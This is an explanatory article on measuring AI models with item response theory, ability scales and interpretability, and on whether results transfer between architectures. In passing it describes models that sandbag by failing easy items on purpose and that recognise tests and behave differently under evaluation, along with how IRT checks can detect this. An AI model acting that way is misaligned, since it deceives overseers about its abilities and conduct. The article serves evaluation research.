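# Behavioral profiles and mechanistic interpretability: which supports claims about AI models that carry over between architectures?

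## What do a behavioral profile and a mechanistic explanation each tell an overseer?

A behavioral profile is a set of estimates of what an AI model can do and tends to do, based only on its inputs and outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computations inside a model cause its behavior. Researchers test their explanations by altering those computations and observing what changes. Both are useful to an overseer, meaning anyone who has to judge a model, such as a regulator, an outside auditor, or a developer's own safety staff. An overseer who has studied one model will usually want to know how much of the result still holds for the next one.

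### Models, architectures and families

A language model is a neural network that takes in and produces text as tokens, which are short chunks such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. Developers train the network by adjusting its parameters, often hundreds of billions of numbers, until it predicts a huge body of text well. They then train it further to follow instructions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, explains that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. For example, nobody writes down how the model should add or translate.

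A model's architecture is the design of its computations. Most language models are transformers. Their characteristic operation, attention, lets the network use information from earlier tokens while it processes the current one, and they normally write one token at a time from left to right. A mixture-of-experts model is usually a transformer in which many small blocks, called experts, replace the one large block in an ordinary layer. A router picks a few experts for each token. *LLM Architecture Gallery*, by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, lists Tencent's Hy4 (November 2026) at 770 billion parameters, of which 49 billion are used for any one token.

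State-space and recurrent models don't use attention. They compress the preceding text into a running summary, called a state, and update it at each token. *When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (2026) explains that these models process long texts efficiently because they don't access earlier tokens directly. The best-known example is Mamba. According to *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon* (2026), Mamba-based designs model language about as well as transformers do, and some developers now combine the two kinds of layer in one network. Diffusion language models complete a response over several passes, filling in many positions at a time, though they may use a transformer.

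A model family is a group of models from one developer that share a design and a training recipe, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Meta's Llama models. Two families can have the same architecture, and a developer can change a family's architecture without changing its name.

### A score, a profile and an explanation

Long addition is a good example because anyone can check the answers. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading 2025 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to add two random numbers of equal length, with 100 problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits. As the numbers grew longer, the accuracy of every model working without tools fell well below 100%, and most of these models already made errors at 20 digits.

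A benchmark is a fixed set of questions like these, and a benchmark score is usually the percentage that a model gets right. That percentage depends on both the model and how many 90-digit sums the testers included. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, compare such scores with the height of the mercury in a thermometer. People trust the height as a measure of temperature because they understand how mercury expands with heat, but they usually have no comparable account of what produces an average accuracy.

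A profile ties success to a property of the model and a property of the question, and the addition study contains a very small one. Bie and colleagues sorted most of the mistakes into two types. In one, the model shifted one of the numbers sideways, misaligning the columns. In the other, it got a borderline carry wrong, either carrying a 1 from a column that added up to 9 or failing to carry from one that added up to 10. These carrying errors looked largely random and independent of each other. If a model gets each borderline carry wrong with probability p, and a sum contains n of them, the chance of a correct answer is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 2% (an invented figure), a sum with 10 borderline carries comes out right 82% of the time, and a sum with 30 only 55%. Knowing p for the model and n for the question lets an overseer predict results on untried sums.

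A full profile has many such numbers. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, estimate 18 abilities for each model and rate how much of each ability every question demands. In their toy example, a model with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) is given a question with demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The model should fail because the question demands level 4 of the second ability and the model has level 2. Ability estimates can also come from item response theory, a set of statistical models from educational testing.

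A mechanistic explanation would give the steps by which the network arrives at the wrong digit. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) looked for those steps in three small models, Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B. A language model writes the leftmost digit of a sum first, although that digit may depend on carries from the right. The researchers therefore trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a property off a network's internal activity, to predict each digit of a three-digit answer while the model was producing the first. In Mistral and Gemma, the probes predicted the first digit well and the last digit poorly, with less than 24% accuracy at every layer. They predicted the middle digit notably better than the last. The researchers concluded that these models look ahead only one column.

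A model that looks only one column ahead when adding 147 + 255 has to guess whether the answer starts with 3 or 4. The middle column adds up to 9, so whether it carries depends on the last column, which the model has not taken into account. For any other middle-column sum, looking one column ahead is enough. If all 19 possible column sums count equally, such a model should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, and Gemma got it right 97.1% of the time. Accuracy should be lower with more numbers to add, because the carries can be larger. With four numbers, 9 of the 37 possible column sums are ambiguous. Accuracy did fall as Baeumel and colleagues added more numbers, and the one-column account predicted the decline.

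The errors fell mostly on a narrow class of sums that can be identified in advance, though an overseer who saw only the 97% figure might have put them down to noise. Baeumel and colleagues confirmed this pattern with both ordinary test questions and probes. Their account is still not a full mechanistic explanation, because a successful probe shows only that some information is present in the network's activity. Researchers need an intervention to show that the network uses it. A full explanation identifies features, which are patterns of internal activity that stand for a recognisable piece of information, and circuits, which are the connected components that carry out a computation.

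### Abilities and propensities

Addition is an ability, something a model can do, and more of an ability never lowers the chance of success on a task. Much of what worries overseers is propensity, what a model tends to do, and too much or too little of a propensity can cause failure. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The $30 gamble is worth $15 on average, compared with $10 for the certain option and $5 for the $500 gamble. A model that avoids risk takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the $500 gamble, though either may be able to work out the averages. The paper also describes a system that is good at assigning staff to tasks but favors people of a certain gender or age, and so makes poor allocations that it has the ability to avoid.

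*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) has since provided rubrics and test questions for 28 propensities, including risk aversion, need for power and the tendency to answer without the necessary knowledge. It cites the European Union's AI Code of Practice as one of the sources that suggest evaluators should consider propensities.

### Four claims an overseer may want to make

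The easiest claim to support is that a model can do a task. Repeated success on fresh questions is enough to show that it can answer questions of that kind. The questions need to be fresh because models train on text from the web, where many test questions and their answers circulate. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that even one copy of a benchmark in the training data can inflate a model's score on it.

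Showing that a model cannot do a task is much harder than showing that it can, because a failure may be due to the conditions of the test. Like its rivals, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at long additions, but when Bie and colleagues let it run code, it usually wrote a short program to do the sum and most of the errors went away. An auditor who had tested the model only without code execution would have been wrong about the product. Barez and colleagues say that behavioral tests "can only confirm presence" of a capability, and they list verifying its absence among the jobs for which mechanistic methods are most needed. They also concede that failing to find a mechanism proves little when researchers search a simplified stand-in for the network, as they often do, because the stand-in may lack a mechanism that the original has.

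Other claims are about tendencies, meaning that a model acts in a certain way in certain situations. For example, an overseer might want to say that a medical assistant admits ignorance when it lacks the information to answer a question. The situations are part of the claim. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues object to the common practice of reporting a single rate for a tendency, because the rate depends on the mix of situations in the test.

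Finally, an overseer may want to claim that a model behaves the same when nobody is testing it. Behavioral evidence for this is hard to collect because collecting it usually means running another test, and the model may recognise that it is being tested (researchers call this evaluation awareness). *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses internal evidence as a possible way around this problem, but nobody has yet established that a given internal feature corresponds to robustly good conduct rather than to a shallow rule that holds only in some circumstances.

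### What it means for a result to transfer

Each of these claims is more useful if the work behind it carries over to other models. But "transfer" can mean three different things, which are easy to confuse.

A method transfers if the same procedure can run on another model. Zhou and colleagues put one battery of questions to 15 models from three families, and the battery can be used on any system that can answer the questions, whatever its architecture. Baeumel and colleagues likewise trained the same kind of probe on three different transformers. Moving an internal method to a different architecture can take more work. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have adapted several such methods to Mamba and to RWKV, a recurrent model, with varying success. In mixture-of-experts models, altering one layer can change which experts the router picks in later layers, which makes it difficult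 to tell what caused the change in the output.

Transfer of scale means that a number has the same meaning on the other model. Level 3 in logical reasoning should indicate the same ability in a GPT model as in a Llama model, and Zhou and colleagues designed their scales so that a model's level does not depend on which other models took the test. Internal measurements can lack this property, as the probe accuracies from the addition study show. For the last digit, accuracy was low in Mistral and Gemma and high in Llama-3. This difference comes from how the models split numbers into tokens, not from greater foresight in Llama-3. Mistral and Gemma write one digit per token, whereas Llama-3 puts three digits in a single token and so has to produce the whole answer at once.

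A finding transfers when what researchers learned about one model is also true of another. Bie and colleagues found that accuracy dropped on long sums for every model they tested without tools. Their finding about the type of error transferred less well. Claude Opus 4.1 mostly got carries wrong, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers. In mechanistic work, Baeumel and colleagues argue that the one-column lookahead also limits Llama-3, despite its different tokens.

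### Why the question matters in practice

Models are replaced too quickly for overseers to study each one afresh. In August 2026, according to Raschka's gallery, the Chinese developer Z.ai released a GLM model that replaced most of the family's usual attention layers with a mechanism called Kimi Delta Attention. GLM-5.4, released in November, returned to the usual attention and ran 28 of its 78 layers twice for every token. An explanation that refers to a particular layer in one of these models has no obvious counterpart in the other, even though both belong to the same family.

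The change affects more than one model family. In *Beyond Standard LLMs*, Raschka wrote that the largest open-weight models (those whose parameters the developer publishes), up to and including MiniMax-M2 of late 2025, were still transformers built on versions of the original attention mechanism. A November 2026 note in Raschka's *Blog and Notes* describes a shift among open-weight models from full attention to hybrid and sparse designs.

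An overseer's access to a model also limits which method they can use. With black-box access, they can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, while white-box access also lets them read and alter its internals. Bie and colleagues needed only black-box access, so they could test GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, whose developers keep the parameters private. Baeumel and colleagues needed white-box access and worked on open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

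### The case for each approach

The main argument for behavioral profiles is that they can cover many models, including new ones and ones whose design is secret. Tests are also fast and cheap to run, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge in a survey of the mechanistic approach. The results cover what people consider when deciding whether to use a model, namely which tasks it will manage and how it is likely to behave. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) extends the idea to agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. Profiles of what an agent does at each step could help overseers notice when a new version behaves differently, even if the records are too long for anyone to read.

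Two models can give the same answers for different reasons. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that one may rely on sound computation and the other on a brittle shortcut, and a test that both pass will not distinguish them. An overseer who understood the mechanisms could predict which model will fail, and on what inputs. The paper argues that this requires explanations to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and that many current ones do not yet meet that standard. Sometimes researchers alter a supposed feature and several unrelated behaviors change along with the intended one, or the same alteration works on one input and fails on a similar one.

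## How does item response theory turn answers into ability estimates?

Item response theory (IRT) starts from a table in which each row is a test taker, each column is an item (one question or task), and each cell records whether that test taker passed that item. From this table alone, IRT estimates each test taker's ability and each item's difficulty. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI measurement, explains that a row often represents more than a model. In tests of agents, it represents a model together with its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step. The estimated ability then partly reflects the scaffold.

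*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) credits the two-parameter model described below to Lord (1952) and Birnbaum (1968). Georg Rasch published a simpler model in 1960. In 2017 the AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo argued that AI evaluation should measure abilities rather than performance on particular tasks. He and Fernando Martínez-Plumed adapted IRT in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), using tasks such as video games as the items and AI systems as the test takers. In 2019 Martínez-Plumed and colleagues applied IRT to machine-learning classifiers, treating each example to be classified as an item.

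### The two-parameter model

The two-parameter model gives the chance that a test taker passes an item:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ (theta) is the test taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The letter a is the item's discrimination, which sets how sharply the probability of success rises with ability around the point where ability equals difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

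A test taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing, because σ(0) = 0.5. With a = 1, an ability one unit above the difficulty gives a 73% chance, and two units above gives 88%. With a = 2, one unit above is enough for 88%, so the item better separates test takers whose abilities are close to its difficulty.

The Rasch model gives all items the same discrimination, so they differ only in difficulty. For multiple-choice questions, researchers often add a guessing parameter c, the chance that a test taker with very low ability picks the right answer. The formula becomes P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)). With four options and c = 0.25, a test taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty answers correctly 62.5% of the time.

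### Finding the ability that best fits the answers

Suppose three items have known difficulties of −1, 0 and 2, and a known discrimination of 1 each. A model passes the first two and fails the third. For any value of θ, the formula gives the probability of each result, and multiplying the three gives the probability of the whole pattern. Multiplying is valid only if the results are independent once ability is fixed. Questions about the same passage of text, for example, may break this assumption.

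| Ability tried (θ) | Passes item with b = −1 | Passes item with b = 0 | Fails item with b = 2 | Whole pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| 1.24 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

Maximum likelihood estimation picks the θ that makes the observed pattern most probable, about 1.24 in this example. A lower θ would make the two passes less likely, and a higher θ would make the failure less likely. The probability is highest where the sum of a(x − P) over all items is zero, with x = 1 for a pass and x = 0 for a failure. When every a is 1, this is the ability at which the expected number of passes equals the actual number. At θ = 1.24, the chances of passing the three items are 0.90, 0.78 and 0.32, which add up to 2.

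Three items are far too few for a precise estimate. Each item contributes a²P(1 − P) of information, and the standard error is one divided by the square root of the total. In the example, the total is 0.48 and the standard error is 1.45, which is larger than the estimate. Maximum likelihood also gives no finite estimate for a model that passes every item, because a higher θ always fits better. Bayesian methods avoid this by combining the answers with a prior, an assumption about which abilities are plausible made before seeing the results.

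### Same score, different pattern

Suppose another model fails the easiest item and passes the other two. It also has two passes, so its estimated ability is also 1.24. But the probability of its pattern is 0.10 × 0.78 × 0.32, or about 0.024, which is about a twentieth of the first model's. The two probabilities differ by a factor of e³ at every ability, where 3 is the gap between the difficulties of the easiest and hardest items.

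Person-fit checks build on this idea by looking for test takers whose answers are improbable even at the ability estimate that best fits them. A language model might produce such a pattern because it memorised some hard questions during training, or because it failed easy ones on purpose (sandbagging). With three items, luck alone will sometimes produce such a pattern, so a useful check needs many more. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that IRT can detect naive sandbagging and reveal that a company has changed the model behind its public interface.

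The two patterns give the same ability estimate only because the items have equal discrimination. If the hardest item had a = 2 instead of 1, the model that passed the two easier items would get θ = 1.19 and the one that failed the easiest would get 2.15, although both would still have two out of three right. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of AI capability, makes the general point that models with equal accuracy can get different ability estimates when their errors fall on items with different discrimination. An overseer who treats accuracy and estimated ability as the same kind of measure may therefore misjudge a model. The second model's large advantage in this example depends on one item and on a correct estimate of that item's discrimination.

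### Why separate scales need linking

In practice nobody knows the difficulties in advance, so the evaluator has to estimate abilities and item properties together. The data don't determine the scale's zero point, because θ and b enter the formula only through their difference, θ − b. Adding the same constant to every θ and every b therefore changes no prediction. If the abilities and difficulties in the example all rise by 100, the model has an ability of 101.24, the items have difficulties of 99, 100 and 102, and every probability stays the same. The size of a unit is also arbitrary, since doubling every θ and b and halving every a leaves the predictions unchanged.

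Evaluators have to fix the scale's zero point and unit by convention. A common choice is to set the average ability of the tested models to 0 and its standard deviation to 1, so each score is relative to the pool of models tested. If one laboratory tests mostly old models and another tests mostly new ones, a score of 0.5 from the second may indicate much more ability than a score of 0.5 from the first. The two laboratories use the same method but don't share a scale. Rubric-based scales try to avoid this dependence on the pool by defining their levels in writing.

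To compare their results, the laboratories need something in common, such as shared questions or models, that they can use to align their scales. This is called linking. Suppose three questions appear in both tests. The first laboratory estimates their difficulties at −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the second at −2, −1 and 0. Each question is 1.5 lower on the second scale, so adding 1.5 to all of the second laboratory's numbers puts them on the first scale, and its estimate of 0.5 becomes 2. If the shared questions were also more spread out on one scale than on the other, the laboratories would have to rescale the numbers as well as shift them.

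In *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025), some human students took exams written by AI and others took exams made of questions from standardized tests. Their pre-test answers served as anchors that put both groups on one ability scale. In AI evaluation, the shared questions often come from the way a benchmark grows. The Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of LiveCodeBench, a growing set of programming problems. Its table covers 72 models and 1,055 problems but is only 88.8% full, because older models attempted only 713 or 880 problems. Both old and new models attempted the early problems, so their abilities can be estimated on one scale.

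Links can also rest on too little shared data. According to *Epoch AI*, a reference page about the research organisation of that name, Anthropic runs a private version of Epoch's capability index with its own benchmarks added. The private and public data overlap so little that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Linking also requires the shared questions to work the same way for both groups of models. If one of the three shared questions above had moved by 3 units while the others moved by 1.5, the laboratories would have reason to suspect that it worked differently for the two groups. This problem, called differential item functioning, is a particular concern when the groups are different model families.

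### Choosing questions as the test goes on

Once evaluators have estimated the difficulties of a large set of questions, they can test a new model on a small subset, using the information formula to choose which ones. When discrimination (a) is 1, a question at the model's level contributes 0.25 to the information, while a question three units easier or harder contributes only 0.045. A standard error of 0.2 requires 100 questions at the model's level, or 25 if their discrimination is 2.

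An adaptive test starts with a rough guess at the model's ability, asks the most informative question for that level, updates the estimate, and repeats. Truong, Tu and colleagues, in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, built such a test for HELM, Stanford's evaluation framework. They first fitted the Rasch model to 183 language models and more than 78,000 questions from 22 datasets, then checked its predictions on held-out answers. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, the Rasch model gave the right one the higher chance of success 83% of the time on average. They then tested Llama 3.1 8B, which they had not used to estimate the questions' difficulties, on a dataset of online comments. Over the first 200 questions, adaptive selection gave estimates significantly closer than random selection did to the ability calculated from all the questions.

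The same work shows that IRT adds little when every model answers the same questions. On the comments dataset, Rasch abilities and average scores correlated at 0.99 and ranked the models identically. This is expected, because the Rasch estimate depends only on the number of correct answers. IRT helps when models have answered different questions, because average scores then depend partly on which questions each model happened to get.

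Estimating the difficulties takes the most work, because many models have to answer every question first. In the underlying 2025 paper, the researchers also trained a model to predict a question's difficulty from its text, which could make adding new questions much less work.

### More than one ability

A single θ assumes that every question measures the same ability. Multidimensional IRT drops this assumption. With two abilities, the formula becomes

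P(success) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)

where a₁ and a₂ say how strongly the item depends on each ability and d plays the role of difficulty. In this form, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in the other. If a₁, a₂ and d are all 1, a model with abilities (2, 0) and a model with abilities (0, 2) both have a 73% chance. Zhou and colleagues illustrate multidimensional models with the task of recognising a person, which one can do from the face or from the voice. Many tasks are less forgiving, like the earlier toy question that a model should fail for lack of a single ability.

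*BenchMIRT*, released by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in September 2026, applies a multidimensional model to 100 language models, 16 benchmarks and more than 34,000 questions. Six of the benchmarks test general reasoning and ten test safety, but Ai2 did not give the program these labels. The analysis produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning. Both reappeared each time the researchers repeated the analysis from scratch.

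Most benchmarks measured what their names suggest, with some exceptions. BBQ, a social bias test that researchers usually count as a safety benchmark, was much more closely associated with reasoning than with safety. In one question, a grandson and a grandfather are trying to book an Uber, and a model can answer incorrectly by confusing the two. WildJailbreak mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that look suspicious. The harmful requests were more closely associated with safety and the harmless ones with reasoning, so the average score combines two different measurements.

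Models that reasoned better got lower scores on WMDP, which tests dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. This happened because Ai2 counted a refusal or a wrong answer as the desired response, and stronger models know more. An overseer could therefore mistake a model's ignorance for good conduct if they relied on a high score.

The dimensions depend on the choice of benchmarks, as Ai2 acknowledges, and the analysis does not identify what each one represents. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), a statistical audit of a safety benchmark, found that one dimension was too few for its data but could not show what the additional ones represented. The direction of a dimension is also arbitrary, because reversing the sign of every θ₁ and every a₁ changes no prediction. In one of Ai2's charts, for example, a lower number on the safety dimension means a safer model.

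The extra detail does not always help. Plain average scores were slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models by expected performance on randomly chosen new questions. Ai2 also warns that somebody could use the method to find the most informative safety questions and remove them, leaving a test that an unsafe model would pass.

### Putting whole benchmarks on one scale

Unlike BenchMIRT, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's benchmark results into one number. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, needed a way to compare models that had not been tested on the same benchmarks. A single benchmark can only distinguish between models within a limited range of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on the advanced mathematics problems of FrontierMath,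 although GPT-2 is much more capable.

They solve this by treating each benchmark as a single item. A model's expected score on a benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which corresponds to discrimination. The original study used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Models tested on several benchmarks linked those benchmarks to one another, and the researchers left out any model with results on three or fewer.

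The units are arbitrary. In the same study, Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.6. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current index, which fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150. Every other model's score, with its margin of error, is relative to those two.

Epoch makes a score meaningful by converting it back into expected results. Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but different slopes. When a model's score rises from 140 to 150, its expected result rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. An overseer can therefore use the index to make a reasonable guess at how a model would do on a benchmark it has not taken. The index can also support broad comparisons between models when the gap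 in their scores is large enough. Epoch has published scores of 147.1 for OpenAI's o3 (90% interval 145.3 to 148.5) and 144.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (142.6 to 147.3). The intervals overlap, so these figures are weak evidence that o3 is the more capable model. o1-mini's score of 136.6 is clearly lower than both.

According to *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), the US government's evaluation center, CAISI, used IRT to combine results when it judged that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier.

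The case for a single number is that benchmarks tend to rank models similarly. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks always put models in the same order. The median was almost as high between benchmarks of different types (0.68) as between those of the same type (0.79).

But an average tendency can mislead us about a particular model. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability score predicted on a software-engineering benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted at locating places in images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse pattern. Epoch AI accepts that a highly specialised model may get a low overall score despite being very capable in its own field, and publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For an overseer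 worried about cyberattacks, the cybersecurity score is more relevant than the overall one.

Developers can also train models to do well on popular benchmarks, which inflates the index. Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. A model's score can also change slightly without the model being retested, because Epoch fits all the data together and new results for other models shift the estimates.

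Because the index uses whole benchmarks, splitting one into two similar halves would make it count twice, even though no answer had changed. Ho and colleagues would prefer to work with individual questions, but for many benchmarks only averages are available. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a shared repository of question-level results, which its creators have used to fit IRT models to several datasets.

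### Few models, many items

AI benchmarks have many more questions than test takers, the reverse of most human exams. In the Stanford AIMS Lab's collection, MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, has results for 48 models on 12,257 questions, and Humanity's Last Exam has results for 19 models on 1,792. With so many questions, an evaluator can estimate a model's ability quite precisely if the estimates of each question's difficulty and discrimination are accurate. But those estimates have to come from only 48 answers per question on MMLU-Pro and 19 on Humanity's Last Exam.

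In the best case, an evaluator would know every test-taker's ability exactly, every ability would match the question's difficulty, and the discrimination would be known to be 1. The standard error of the difficulty would then be 0.06 with 1,000 students, 0.29 with 48 models, and 0.46 with 19 models. Real estimates are less precise, because the evaluator doesn't know the abilities or the discrimination, and many questions are much too easy or too hard for the models tested.

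A question's difficulty is even harder to estimate when the models' abilities are clustered. Suppose half of the models have abilities near −2 and half near 2, and every strong model passes a question while every weak one fails it. If the discrimination is high, a difficulty of −0.5 fits these results about as well as 0.5. But a new model with an ability of 0 would probably pass if the difficulty were −0.5 and probably fail if it were 0.5.

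Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, measured how much these conditions reduce the reliability of IRT results. Nobody knows the true ability of a real language model, so they used simulations. They generated artificial tables of answers under three common IRT models, using realistic item properties and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks. They then ran four estimation tools on the tables and checked, across 18,000 simulation conditions, whether the results supported reliable conclusions about model rankings, predicted performance and item properties.

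Two of the tools are long established. Marginal maximum likelihood estimates the item properties first, averaging over an assumed distribution of abilities, usually a bell curve. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws thousands of samples from the range of values that fit the data, which is thorough but slow. The other two are built for large datasets. Variational inference replaces the exact range of plausible values with a simpler approximation that is faster to compute. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) introduced the pseudo-Siamese estimator, which uses paired neural networks to estimate the properties of models and items.

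None of the tools was a safe choice in every setting. The classical ones could become impossible to run on large benchmarks. The scalable ones could produce unreliable rankings and item properties when there were few models or when abilities did not follow a bell curve. The second failure is more dangerous for an overseer because the program still returns a full set of plausible numbers. The simulations also favored IRT because their artificial answers followed an IRT model, which answers from real language models may not do.

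These findings bear on BenchMIRT, which has 100 models and 34,000 questions. Its two dimensions reappeared in every run, which is good evidence for the dimensions but much weaker evidence for the estimated difficulty of any one question, because all the runs used the same 100 models. The Epoch index has only 41 items, each a benchmark, so it is small enough for Epoch to use MCMC.

Jiang and colleagues recommend matching the claim to the data by having enough models for the inference and running diagnostic checks before trusting the estimates. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) gives an example of such checks. It runs every model on every question several times, which yields more information than a single pass or failure, and examines how often the results contradict the ordering of models and questions that IRT assumes. It also uses an IRT model with one difficulty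 per question and no separate discrimination, which leaves fewer quantities to estimate but will fit badly if some questions discriminate much better than others.

They and Epoch both check that the MCMC calculation has converged. Epoch runs four independent chains of samples, requires them to agree closely, and reruns the calculation with more samples if they don't. This guards against errors in the computation, but all four chains can give the same wrong difficulty if the 48 models used in the fit were a poor sample. Predicting the answers of models left out of the fit is a more direct test, and it matters most for a new model that is stronger than any in the original pool.

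## Can abilities be measured on scales that do not depend on which models were tested?

An IRT scale normally takes its zero point and unit from the models used to fit it, so a model's score can change when other models are added. Evaluators can avoid this by fixing the difficulty of each question without looking at how any model answers it. Zhou and colleagues rate what each question demands, using written descriptions of each level of demand. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures difficulty by how long skilled people take on the same tasks it gives to models.

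Zhou and colleagues released their study in March 2025, and *Nature* published it in April 2026. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) presents the study as resolving a long-running dispute about whether AI can reason. According to the article, researchers reached contradictory answers because their tests required very different levels of the same abilities.

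### Rating what a question demands

The method starts with 18 rubrics. Each defines one kind of demand a question can make and describes its levels, from 0 (no demand) to 5+. Three example questions illustrate each level. Eleven rubrics cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other people's minds. Five cover knowledge, such as that of the natural sciences or everyday life.

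A well-known test from child psychology shows how the ratings work. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Predicting where Sally will look for it requires tracking her false belief that it is still in the basket. Zhou and colleagues suggest this question may be at level 4 for modelling minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A puzzle about what follows from "all A are B" and three similar premises may be at level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for modelling minds.

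The last two rubrics cover things that make a question harder without requiring more of any ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in textbooks, tests or on the web, where a model could have memorised it. Volume depends on how long a competent person would need to answer. For example, a model that gets simple sums right 95% of the time will pass only about 60% of questions that each require ten correct sums, although no single sum is harder. Without a volume rating, an evaluator might conclude that the model is weak at arithmetic. A separate rating, unguessability, gives the chance that a guess will fail, which is 75% for a question with four options.

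Having people rate thousands of questions on every rubric would be very expensive, so the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o. It rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. Five people also rated a sample, and their agreement with one another averaged 0.83 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. The five raters then settled on a consensus rating for each question in the sample. GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus averaged 0.86 and was about 0.75 on the rubric where it was lowest.

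The ratings can reveal a poor benchmark before any model takes it. A set of Chinese civil-service exam questions is supposed to test logical reasoning, but the questions also demand a good deal of almost every other ability, so a low score could have many causes. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time have questions that cover too narrow a range of difficulty to separate models well.

### From ratings to abilities

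To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, Zhou and colleagues group questions by their rating on that rubric and calculate how often the model succeeds at each level. They leave out every question that has a higher rating on some other rubric. If a question is at level 2 for natural science but level 5 for logic, for example, a model that fails it may have failed because of the logic. For natural science, this leaves about 3,800 of the 16,108 questions.

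They then fit a logistic curve, called the model's characteristic curve, to the success rates, which usually fall as the level rises. The model's ability is the level at which this curve crosses 50%. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, so it should succeed on about half of the questions at level 4.3, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5.

The mix of questions affects this number much less than it affects an average score. Llama-3.1-405B got 62% of the natural-science questions right. If a tester added 500 more copies of each of the 699 level-5 questions, the model's average would drop below 40%. But its success rate at level 5 would stay the same, so the curve and the ability of 4.3 would not change. Other models don't affect the result, because the calculation uses only Llama's answers. By contrast, earlier studies that used factor analysis to look for language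 models' basic abilities found different ones within a few months, as the pool of models changed.

The ability estimate does depend on a choice about the top of the scale. The researchers add an artificial point to every fit, which sets the model's chance of success at level 20 to zero, and give this point half of the total weight. The point has little effect on the estimate for a model whose success rate falls below 50% within the range of the real questions. But some of the strongest models have abilities above 5, the last level that the rubrics describe separately, and for them the artificial point helps determine the estimate. Models released since then are stronger still, and measuring them properly requires harder questions and rubrics with more levels, which the researchers expect to add.

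### What the profiles showed about 15 models

Six of the 15 models were OpenAI's, ranging from the old Babbage-002, which got 10% of the questions right, to o1, which got 84%. Five were Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The other four were small Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1, a process called distillation.

Knowledge depended mostly on size, and large models scored higher than small or distilled ones, whichever family they belonged to. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, were clearly better at logical and quantitative reasoning. They were also better at identifying relevant information and at modelling minds, and this was true even of a distilled model with 7 billion parameters. Ordinary models tended to plateau around level 4 on these two scales, while reasoning models still had some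 success on harder questions. The result for modelling minds is tentative because only about 300 questions in the battery test it.

How a developer trained a model seems to have mattered more than the family it belonged to. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's distilled models had similar strengths despite having different developers and sizes. But the models were not chosen to separate the effects of size, age and training. None of them is known to be anything other than a transformer, so the study gives no evidence about whether the scales would describe a state-space or diffusion model equally well.

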